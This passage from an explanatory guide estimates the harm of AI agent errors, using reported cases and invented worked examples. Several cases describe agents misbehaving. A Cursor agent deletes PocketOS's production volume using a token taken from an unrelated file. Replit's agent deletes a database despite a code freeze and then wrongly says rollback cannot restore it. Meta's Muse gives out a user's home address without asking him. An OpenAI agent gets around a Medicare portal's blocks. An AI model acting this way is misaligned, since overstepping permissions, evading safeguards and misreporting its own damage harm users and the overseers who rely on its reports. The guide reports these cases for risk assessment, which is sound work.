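| Passwords and keys | The password or key itself, often within minutes | Anything an outsider read or copied with it first | Cancel it at once, then check the logs for use |
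| Card numbers | The card and its number | The purchase history and name leaked with it | Tell the card issuer, watch for fraud, refund losses |
| Home addresses | Very little, short of moving house | The fact that others know where the person lives | Take down the copy, ask recipients to delete it, warn the person quickly |
| Health records | Nothing, although a clinic can correct false entries | Knowledge of a diagnosis or treatment | Remove copies, tell the patient, offer help with the consequences |
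| Biometrics (fingerprints, face scans) | Sometimes the stored template that a system compares against | The finger or face | Stop accepting that biometric alone, delete the templates, require a second proof |

Passwords are the least harmful entry only if someone knows about the leak. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's settings and leaked the live passwords among them. Each password could be replaced, but it remained usable until someone replaced it.

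The harm from a leaked address depends heavily on whose address it is. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, messaged him that Robb was there, all without Robb's knowledge. Robb had granted an "always allow" permission but thought Muse would still check with him first, which suggests that the permission was badly designed as well as carelessly given. The leak exposed one address to one person, and Robb and the buyer made amends, but Robb pointed out that it could have gone far worse for someone more vulnerable.

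Chat transcripts don't fit into any one row of the table, because customers type whatever they like. The 302.ai logs contained names, birth dates and home addresses that users had apparently supplied themselves. It is safest to assume that a store of transcripts contains some of everything in the table.

### What breaches cost, and how long they last

The most widely quoted figures come from IBM's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, 12 per cent more than a year earlier. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), detection and escalation together with lost business make up 63 per cent of the cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* reports that the sample was 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

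The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collects the data, and IBM sponsors the study and analyses the results. IBM also sells AI and automation tools for security, which is a reason for particular caution about the finding that using such tools extensively saves $1.93 million per breach.

The average is a poor value for L. IBM's figures on AI concern attacks that use AI or target it, not agents that leak data by mistake. The breaches also tend to be large, with an average of 39,500 records in India, for example, according to IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026). Dividing the cost by the number of records doesn't correct for size, because a company may need much the same lawyers and investigators for 50 records as for 5,000. Most importantly, the average covers only the organisation's costs, which may never include the loss to a patient whose employer learns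 of her illness.

Organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Complicated breaches probably account for some of that difference, because they take longer to resolve and would have cost more anyway. The survey also can't include organisations that never discovered their breach.

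For accidental leaks, the time to detection depends mostly on who sees the data first. An employee told Mac about his bank balances, and Robb found out within a day because a stranger came to his house. The manufacturer in Glow's report learned of its leak only from Glow. A customer who sees someone else's order in a chat window may close it and tell nobody.

### Notifying the authorities and the people affected

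Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller need not do this if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response, and give approximate numbers of people and records where possible. The controller can supply details in stages. A supplier that processes data on the controller's behalf, such as a chatbot provider, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it need not report.

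Under Article 34, the organisation must also tell the affected people directly, in clear and plain language and without undue delay, when the risk to them is likely to be high. It need not do so if the data was unreadable to outsiders, for instance because it was encrypted, or if the organisation has since made the high risk unlikely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must make a public announcement or do something equally effective instead. Exposure to the organisation's own staff can also count as a breach, because the GDPR's definition covers unauthorised access. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations notify authorities only of high-risk breaches, within 96 hours, so organisations should check which version is in force.

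Notifying people of a leak can compensate for some of the harm, but it doesn't make the data private again. A customer whose card number has leaked can get a new card, while a patient who learns that his diagnosis has leaked can prepare for questions, but the people who read it still know. The notification deadline also starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the leak, so a company can comply fully even if its customers' data has already been public for months.

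### The estimate to write down

Before an agent gets a function that can disclose data, whoever decides on its authority should write down three figures:

- **Records reachable in one action.** This is the largest number of people whose data one call can show or send. It should come from the technical limit, not from typical use.
- **Share that is unchangeable.** This is the proportion of those records with at least one item that the person cannot replace, such as a home address or a diagnosis.
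- **Time to detection.** This is how long wrong disclosures would continue before someone able to stop them found out. A team can measure it by having the agent disclose a made-up record and timing the response.

In a hypothetical example, a hotel booking site's agent has two such functions. It shows guests their bookings in a chat, and about once a day it shows a guest someone else's booking. It also emails hotels their lists of arriving guests, and has once sent a list to the wrong hotel. In both cases, 30 per cent of the records include a home address or a note about a disability.

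| | Showing a booking in chat | Emailing an arrivals list |
|---|---|---|
| Records reachable in one action | 1 | 2,000 |
| Share that is unchangeable | 30% | 30% |
| Time to detection | 10 days | 1 day |
| Wrong disclosures before detection | 10 | 1 |
| People with unchangeable data exposed | 3 | 600 |

If the site checks a sample of chats and finds the first fault in five days instead of ten, it halves the number of people exposed. Faster detection does not reduce the 600, because the first wrong email already contains the whole list. Limiting each email to one day's arrivals, say 40 guests, would reduce that number to 12.

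## Estimating harm from deleted data and downtime

A deletion is usually easier to undo than a leak, because another copy of the data may exist and nobody has to forget what they saw. In the wholesaler's formula, r (the chance that someone undoes the error) can be close to 1. But many services can't run until they get their data back, and c, the cost of undoing the error, should include the business they lose in the meantime. For a busy service, c can be thousands of times the £5 it cost to restore one of the wholesaler's accounts.

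### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS, a car rental software company, lost its database on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for trying out changes. The agent found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

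To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single command. The volume turned out to hold the live data of PocketOS's customers, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume. Nine seconds later, PocketOS could reach neither the data nor those backups, and its newest usable backup was three months old.

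When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Newspapers quoted this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises being skeptical of such details because they come from the chatbot itself. The command and the token are better evidence, since Railway confirms both.

Crane restored the old backup, which got the service running again, but the previous three months' reservations were missing. On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them, and he expected that to take weeks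 to sort out.

The complete outage lasted less than 30 hours, although many reports describe a 30-hour outage, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's "30+ hours" was the time between the deletion and his post, and customers were already working from the old backup when he posted. They were without recent data for more than 30 hours, because Crane didn't announce the recovery until Sunday.

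Railway employee Abdelwahab presents the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It gives the same explanation of how the deletion happened but differs on the token and the backups.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token gave full access, and nothing warned him of it | Tokens limited to one project existed, but Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick |
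| Backups | The deletion destroyed them along with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site |
| Recovery | Railway couldn't tell him after 30 hours whether it was possible | Railway recovered all the data |

The two accounts of the recovery are compatible, because Crane wrote his before the data was restored. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and that Crane agreed. So most of the delay seems to have come from reaching someone who could fix the problem, even though Crane had publicly alerted Cooper and a colleague within ten minutes of the deletion.

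Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying live systems. Leib reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic replied to ABC News's request for comment.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and he has a point about both. A command that destroys a customer's live data shouldn't take effect instantly, and Railway has since added a delay. But PocketOS also left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and had no recent backup stored elsewhere.

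Other Railway customers could not rely on the same recovery. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway told a customer that the same command had permanently deleted their data. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted the tables inside a database asked for the recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a whole volume. A deletion that looks smaller can therefore be harder to recover from, and an estimate of r for one kind of deletion is weak evidence about r for another.

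### What Replit's agent claimed about rollback

Technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, when it deleted a live database (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing during a "code freeze", which was still in effect when it deleted the data.

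Replit's rollback function returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that rollback could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried it anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. He could have learned this earlier from Replit's introductory documentation, which, as quoted by The Stack, said rollback covered database changes.

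Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that customers could restore an entire project with one click. He also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025), and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim, and that seems right. An agent that has just misjudged what a command would do is an unreliable source on whether the damage can be reversed, so an employee should check the backups directly. A false report that the data is gone can also make the loss worse, because Replit's rollback discards all changes made after the saved state. Someone who believed the agent and spent two days rebuilding the database would have to give up that work to restore the original.

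In the Replit case, The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for what looked like a quickly built test project, and nobody reported that Lemkin had to turn customers away. The case therefore shows only that data may survive after everyone believes it is gone. Railway had returned PocketOS's bookings by Sunday, but the renters had arrived on Saturday, so recovering the data did not prevent harm from the downtime.

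### Recovery time and recovery point

Two figures describe how well an organisation can recover. Recovery time is how long it takes to restore the service. Recovery point is how much data the organisation loses because the last usable copy predates it, usually expressed in hours.

A disruption with no reported link to AI shows the difference between downtime and deleted data. The Center for Open Science (COS) runs OSF, a site where researchers store and share their work. OSF's database failed early on 23 May 2025, and staff learned of the problem within about ten minutes. They took the site offline and restored a backup from 10:03 the previous evening. The site was working again after about 4.5 hours, but COS could not recover anything researchers had added or changed in the roughly 7.5 hours before the failure.

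| Restoration | Recovery time | Recovery point |
|---|---|---|
| OSF | About 4.5 hours | About 7.5 hours |
| PocketOS, from its own old backup | Less than about 30 hours | Three months |
| PocketOS, from Railway's copy | About two days | No reported loss |

PocketOS's two restorations show that an organisation may have to choose between reducing downtime and recovering more data. An old copy gets customers working sooner, while a newer one may take longer to obtain. Using the old copy first also creates extra work, because someone has to merge the new bookings customers enter into it with the better copy when that arrives.

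The backup schedule limits how recent the recovery point can be. Under the daily schedule that Railway offers, a customer can lose up to 24 hours of data even if the backup works perfectly. If an error corrupts data unnoticed, the usable recovery point is even older, because the newest backups contain corrupted data too.

Recovery time is easy to underestimate because copying the data back is only one step. Someone first has to notice the error, decide that restoring the data is the right response, and find a person with permission to do it. The UK Ministry of Justice restored an internal data catalogue within 2.5 hours, well within its target, but staff found that the administrator password was missing from the team's shared store and that their instructions needed a clear list of steps. Small problems like these could easily add hours on a weekend, but an organisation can find them beforehand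 by rehearsing a recovery.

### What seven hours cost an invented shop

Consider an invented online shop that takes £20,000 an hour. An agent tidying up old records deletes the order database, and the site stops working. Staff take an hour to notice the problem and decide what to do, then six hours to restore the database. The shop expects 40 per cent of the sales it misses to be lost for good, so the outage costs

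£20,000 × (1 + 6) × 0.4 = £56,000

in lost sales. The other £84,000 is postponed: customers who found the site down come back later and buy the same things. Counting the full £140,000 as a loss would more than double the estimate.

The shop can check the 40 per cent against its own records by comparing sales in the days after an earlier outage with sales in an ordinary week. If it missed £140,000 during the outage and then took £84,000 more than usual, about 60 per cent of the missed sales came back and 40 per cent were lost. The lost share depends heavily on what the shop sells. Someone choosing a sofa will probably return tomorrow, while someone who needs a birthday present by then will buy it elsewhere. The lost share also tends to rise with the length of the outage, because a customer who would wait an hour may not wait a day.

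Lost sales are also larger than lost profit, because the shop keeps the goods it didn't sell. If goods and delivery account for half the price, £56,000 in lost sales is £28,000 in lost profit. That loss, plus any overtime and emergency help, is the figure to compare with the cost of an approval or a better backup.

Each hour of downtime costs this shop £8,000 in permanently lost sales, which makes it easy to see which improvements are worth paying for.

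| Situation | Hours down | Sales lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 7 | £56,000 |
| Staff notice and decide in 10 minutes | 6 hours 10 minutes | About £49,000 |
| Staff restore the database in 2 hours | 3 | £24,000 |
| Staff wait 30 hours for the hosting provider, which then restores the data in 30 minutes | 31.5 | £252,000 |

The delays in the last row come from PocketOS. That row uses the same 40 per cent as the others, which is probably too low for an outage of more than a day.

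Moving risky work to the night saves money only if someone is awake to notice an error. Suppose the shop takes only £3,000 an hour at night, and the agent deletes the database at two in the morning. Nobody notices until eight, and the six-hour restoration then runs through the busy part of the day. The shop loses £18,000 in sales overnight and £120,000 during the day, and 40 per cent of that total is £55,200, almost the same as before.

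The missing orders are a separate cost. The shop backs up its database every hour, so the restored copy may lack up to an hour of orders, which is 400 orders at £50 each, or £20,000. The customers have already paid, so the shop hasn't lost these sales, but it doesn't know what to send them. It can rebuild the orders from payment records and confirmation emails, as Crane did. At five minutes per order, this would take about 33 hours of staff time. With a daily backup, there could be 9,600 missing orders, which would take 800 hours to rebuild, and some customers would demand a refund long before staff reached their orders.

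Even if every record is restored, the deletion can at best be compensated for, because customers tried to use the site while it was down. The cost of compensation rises with every hour of downtime.

### Penalties, and losses that fall on other people

Contracts can add to the cost of downtime. A company that provides a service to other businesses often promises a level of availability and credits them if it falls short. A promise of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a seven-hour outage is nearly ten times the limit.

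Suppose the invented shop also runs ordering pages for 50 small sellers, who each pay it £400 a month. Its contract gives them back a quarter of the monthly fee after an outage this long, which costs the shop £5,000. If each seller normally takes £200 an hour and loses 40 per cent of missed sales for good, the sellers together lose £28,000 in sales. The credit covers less than a fifth of that, so a shop that counts only its own penalties will underestimate the harm. The credit the shop gets from its own hosting provider is likely to be just as inadequate.

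PocketOS's customers were in the same position as the sellers. Crane says that some of them cannot operate without his software, and they had to do emergency work because of a deletion they neither caused nor could have prevented. He argues that hosting providers should publish binding recovery times. These would help a company like his estimate its own recovery time, but a credit paid afterwards would not undo the disruption to a rental company's Saturday morning.

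Multiplying hours of downtime by hourly sales doesn't work for services that sell nothing. If a government portal goes down for seven hours on the last day for claiming a benefit, the formula gives a loss of zero. The authority can repair most of that harm by extending the deadline, but an extension doesn't help someone who needed to book an urgent medical appointment that afternoon. It is more useful to estimate how many people will need the service during an outage and how many of them can't wait, and to keep a telephone line or paper form ready for those who can't.

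### Outages at Amazon and the price of review

A faulty change to a service's code or settings can take it down even if no data is deleted. Amazon and the Financial Times have publicly disputed whether AI tools caused several outages of this kind.

The first dispute was about a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's claim in its title. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon then made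 peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Even if the outage lasted 13 hours, it probably did much less harm than a seven-hour outage at the invented shop, because people can usually look at a spending report the next day.

The outages of March 2026 were more serious. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checkout, account details and prices for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

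Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. Its other explanation, that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, is more convincing. As with the leak at Meta, an AI system that could only give advice contributed to harm because a person with more authority acted on its advice.

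The size of the loss is uncertain. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites a reported 6.3 million lost orders from the outage of 5 March. Amazon hasn't said that this was the incident involving the AI tool, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of harm from AI. Some of those shoppers presumably ordered later. It is also unclear whether AI tools make outages more frequent. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, a summary of reporting by The Register, Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that they do, but it has published no data that would let anyone check.

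Accounts of the new review rules also conflict. *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, a Decoder article that relies on the Financial Times, describes a rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires engineers to document changes and get two reviews before releasing them. The reset covers 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. If it applies to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI, it could be consistent with Amazon's denial.

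The wholesaler's formula shows when it is worth reviewing a change that engineers can quickly reverse. Suppose two reviews cost the invented shop £100 in engineers' time and catch 60 per cent of faulty changes. A faulty change to the checkout takes the site down for an hour before someone reverses it, which loses the shop £8,000 in sales, of which £4,000 is profit. The reviews are worthwhile if more than about one change in 24 would cause such an outage. If reversing the change takes seven hours instead, the threshold falls to about one in 168. A faulty change to the page that lists the shop's opening hours costs almost nothing whether it lasts one hour or seven, so the shop can let an agent edit that page without review.

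## Estimating harm from exploited security flaws

A security flaw is a mistake in code or settings that lets people do something they shouldn't. It can remain in a live service harmlessly for months and then cause a leak, an outage or both in an afternoon. In the wholesaler's formula, r (the chance that someone undoes the error) is close to 1 until an attacker uses the flaw. It then drops sharply, and the organisation often doesn't notice.

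### From faulty code to intrusion

In an invented example, a council runs a website where residents apply for parking permits. On 3 March a coding agent writes a page where residents can download their applications, but leaves out the check that stops them from downloading other people's. The page goes live on 4 March. On 20 March a stranger notices the flaw. On 22 March he copies 9,000 applications and uses information in them to give himself a staff account. On 30 March an employee spots the missing check and restores the old version of the site.

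| Stage | What a rollback achieves | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has written the flaw (3 March) | Restores everything | Nothing |
| The flaw is live (4 March) | Restores everything | Nothing, but the council has to establish that nobody used it |
| Someone has found it (20 March) | Closes the entrance in time | A stranger who knows that the site has had such a flaw |
| Someone has used it (22 March) | Closes the entrance | The copied applications, the intruder's account and anything he changed |

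Under the strict definition, the error stopped being restorable on 20 March, because an outsider had seen it. In practice, the council could still have avoided any loss until 22 March. It could not tell the middle two stages apart, because an outsider who notices a flaw and does nothing leaves little trace.

The rollback on 30 March doesn't remove the intruder, because he can now log in with his staff account instead of using the flaw. To get rid of him, the council has to review every account, replace every password and key he could have read, and look for changes he made elsewhere. If it can't be sure of finding them all, it has to rebuild the site from a copy that predates 22 March, which means losing or re-entering newer applications. It also has to date the intrusion correctly, or the backup will restore his account. None of this brings back the 9,000 applications, which include home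 addresses and other data that residents cannot replace.

### How often AI-written code is flawed

The analysis of AI-written C programs that Ghanem cites is a poor guide to websites because C allows memory errors that most web languages prevent.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler, Chibotaru and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the council's situation. It tests models on 392 tasks that involve building the server side of small web applications, then attacks the results. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original test, produced working code in 62 per cent of tasks. On average across the models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. A team that checked only whether the code worked would have released these vulnerable programs.

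Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave more than 100 models 80 short tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. The models introduced a security flaw in 45 per cent of cases. Newer and larger models more often wrote code that worked, but their code was not noticeably more secure. Veracode chose tasks with both a safe and an unsafe solution, so the figure doesn't apply to all AI-written changes. Many changes, such as a new colour for a button, give little opportunity for a flaw.

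Neither test included human programmers, but *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial comparison. The researchers gave coding agents 200 feature requests from open-source projects, all of which human programmers had originally implemented with a security flaw. With Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, one agent produced working solutions for 61 per cent of the requests, but only 10.5 per cent of its solutions were secure. Because the humans' first attempts at the same requests were all insecure, this poor result shows that agents make the same kinds of security mistakes as people, but not that they do worse.

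*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The code from three models was simpler than the human code but contained more high-risk security flaws. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 changes to open-source projects in December 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many problems of all kinds in those written with AI. CodeRabbit could not confirm that people had written all of the "human" changes unaided.

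All of these figures come from older, less capable models, so the current rate may well be lower. An organisation can estimate its own rate by having a security specialist review a sample of the agent's past changes, particularly those that affect login, permissions or stored data. The published evidence does show that code can pass its ordinary tests and still be unsafe.

### The Moltbook database

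Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had built it from his design and that he had written none of the code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the database lacked rules limiting what each visitor could see. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), anyone who found the gap could read about 1.5 million access tokens for the agents' accounts, some 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, and could also change posts.

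Wiz alerted Moltbook on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the gap within hours, though it took several attempts. After the first fixes, Wiz found that outsiders could still alter posts, and then that more of the database was open. An organisation that counts the days of exposure only up to its first patch may therefore underestimate them.

Wiz's researchers got into the database, which showed that misuse was possible, but Wiz did not report any malicious use. 404 Media reported that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw. Both found it within days of the launch, so someone malicious could have found it too. Moltbook could replace the tokens, but it would have needed complete records of who read the database to show that nobody had copied the messages.

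Schlicht's case also shows how a setting can end up being no one's responsibility when a person builds with an AI tool. The AI built a working site without the necessary restriction, and nobody who knew enough to notice the omission checked the site before it opened to the public. Releasing it to a few users first would not have helped much, because an attacker needs only one opening.

### How long a flaw stays harmless

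Statistics on how fast attackers work mostly concern published flaws in widely used software. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that in 2023 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of five days after its patch was released. Its report *M-Trends 2026* estimated the 2025 average at minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically began before a patch existed. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that in the first half of 2025 attackers had used 32 per cent of the flaws on its list by the day they were disclosed.

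Australian officials also say that attackers have become much faster. In an advisory on advanced AI under the Protective Security Policy Framework, its security rules for agencies, the government warned that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation is shrinking from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026). He gave no data for either number, and it isn't clear which flaws he meant.

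A simple model shows what such figures imply. If an attacker is equally likely to start using a flaw at any moment, the chance that nobody has used it after a time d is

r = e^(−d/T)

where T is the average time until someone does. To keep r at 0.9, the organisation has to close the flaw within about a tenth of T.

| Average time to exploitation (T) | Time to close the flaw if r is to stay at 0.9 |
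|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Burke, for the past) | About three months |
| 5 days (Mandiant, for 2023) | About 13 hours |
| 10 hours (Burke, for 2026) | About one hour |

With a T of 10 hours, a team that patches the next morning, 15 hours later, has a more than 75% chance of being too late. The table is too pessimistic for an average flaw, because these statistics count only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most published ones. The table also assumes that a patch exists. At minus seven days, there is no safe patching time.

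Unlike these, a flaw that an agent writes into the council's own website is not published. Neither attackers nor the council are told about it, so T may be longer, but the flaw also stays open longer. No good figures exist for this kind of flaw. AI tools that search for weaknesses will probably shorten T here as well. In June 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* warned that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date within months, which is a reason to revisit any estimate of T regularly.

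When a patch isn't ready, an organisation can still take the service offline. In October 2026 researchers found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that they used an OpenAI model. Digi24's *„Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi* reports that several governments temporarily closed their websites to protect them. This is an easy choice for a parking permit site, since residents can apply a day later but cannot get their privacy back after a leak. The choice is much harder for a service that people need the same day.

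### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, through a flaw in an old government website. In its *Terms of Reference* for a review, the prime minister's department (PM&C) confirms that a non-public OpenAI model caused a cyber incident during an internet research task.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and it had found a way around them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

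| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets in and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the flaw | 88 |

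Some outlets date the intrusion to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, probably because of time zones.

The known harm was small. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no individual claims or medical histories. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything or set up ongoing access.

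OpenAI could report only on its own agent, though. Anyone else could have exploited the same flaw for at least those 88 days, and presumably for some time before. An attacker who could also create files on the server might have left a way back in. Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network. How reassuring that is depends on how far back the agency's own records go. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites The Guardian.

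Every delay made it harder to settle that question or repair any damage. On 19 June the agency could have closed the flaw, copied the server's records while they were complete and compared its files with the previous day's backup. How much of this was still possible in September isn't public. If the agency had followed a typical backup schedule such as Railway's, its monthly copy from 1 June would have expired on 29 August, after OpenAI recorded the incident but before it sent its email.

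OpenAI found the intrusion only when it went back over billions of test and training runs, and the agency's systems had not detected it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he said the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He attributed the delay to staff treating the breach as a technical matter and looking for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If OpenAI's description is right, the improvement came from monitoring and a decision to report early rather than from better model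 behaviour.

In November the government said it would make AI companies report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. A reporting duty could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion.

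### Days, access and evidence

Whoever decides whether an agent may change live code or settings should first write down how many days a flaw would stay open, what an intruder could reach through it, and what evidence would show that no one had exploited it.

The count of days starts when the flaw goes live and ends when someone has closed it and checked the fix. For the council, this was 26 days. If the council looks for flaws once a month, it should plan for at least 30.

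An attacker's access depends on the permissions of the account the page runs under, which may cover far more than the page displays. The council's download page ran under an account that could read every application. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to give accounts used by internet-facing services only the access they need, to separate those services from each other and to collect their security logs centrally. If the account could read only the current year's 2,000 applications, the same flaw would expose 2,000 people instead of 9,000.

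Evidence that nobody exploited a flaw has to come from complete logs of who opened which record, stored where an intruder can't alter them. A lack of complaints proves very little. Suppose the council keeps its logs for 14 days. On 30 March the logs go back to 16 March, so they show the stranger copying files on the 22nd, but the council can't rule out another intruder in the 12 days before 16 March. With 90 days of logs, it could tell exactly which residents to warn.

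Without such logs, the council has to treat any flaw in the page as if someone had exploited it. If warning and helping each of 9,000 residents costs £10, L is at least £90,000. A £100 security review that catches 60 per cent of flaws is then worthwhile if more than about one change in 540 would expose the applications. The council can reasonably let the agent change the site's layout without review, but a person should review every change to login, permissions or stored data.

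## Estimating harm to public trust

A company can restore its database, patch the flaw and pay every refund, and still have fewer customers than before. How long trust takes to return has to be measured, and it can differ between customers who stay and those who leave. Customers who stay may rely on the service again within weeks because they see it working, but those who leave don't see that and may never come back.

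### How a wrong answer loses customers

Suppose a broadband provider's support chatbot tells customers who are moving house that they must pay an £80 transfer fee that does not exist. It gives this answer to 3,000 customers over two weeks before an employee notices.

Some customers believe the chatbot and leave to avoid the fee. The provider can win some of them back by quickly telling them that moving is free. Others learn from an employee or a forum that the chatbot made the fee up, and decide that they can't rely on anything the provider tells them. A correction does little to regain their trust, since they already know the right answer.

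The size of the second group depends on who hears about the error and whom they blame. A forum post can reach thousands of people who never used the chatbot. They may blame the provider or conclude that chatbots in general are unreliable. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalise more from one government algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one official's failure to other officials. A public authority can therefore lose trust because another authority's system failed, even if its own works well.

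The company then has to respond. It may be tempted to blame the chatbot, but courts in Canada and Germany have rejected that defence.

### Why a company answers for its chatbot

An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page with the actual rule, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and then applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

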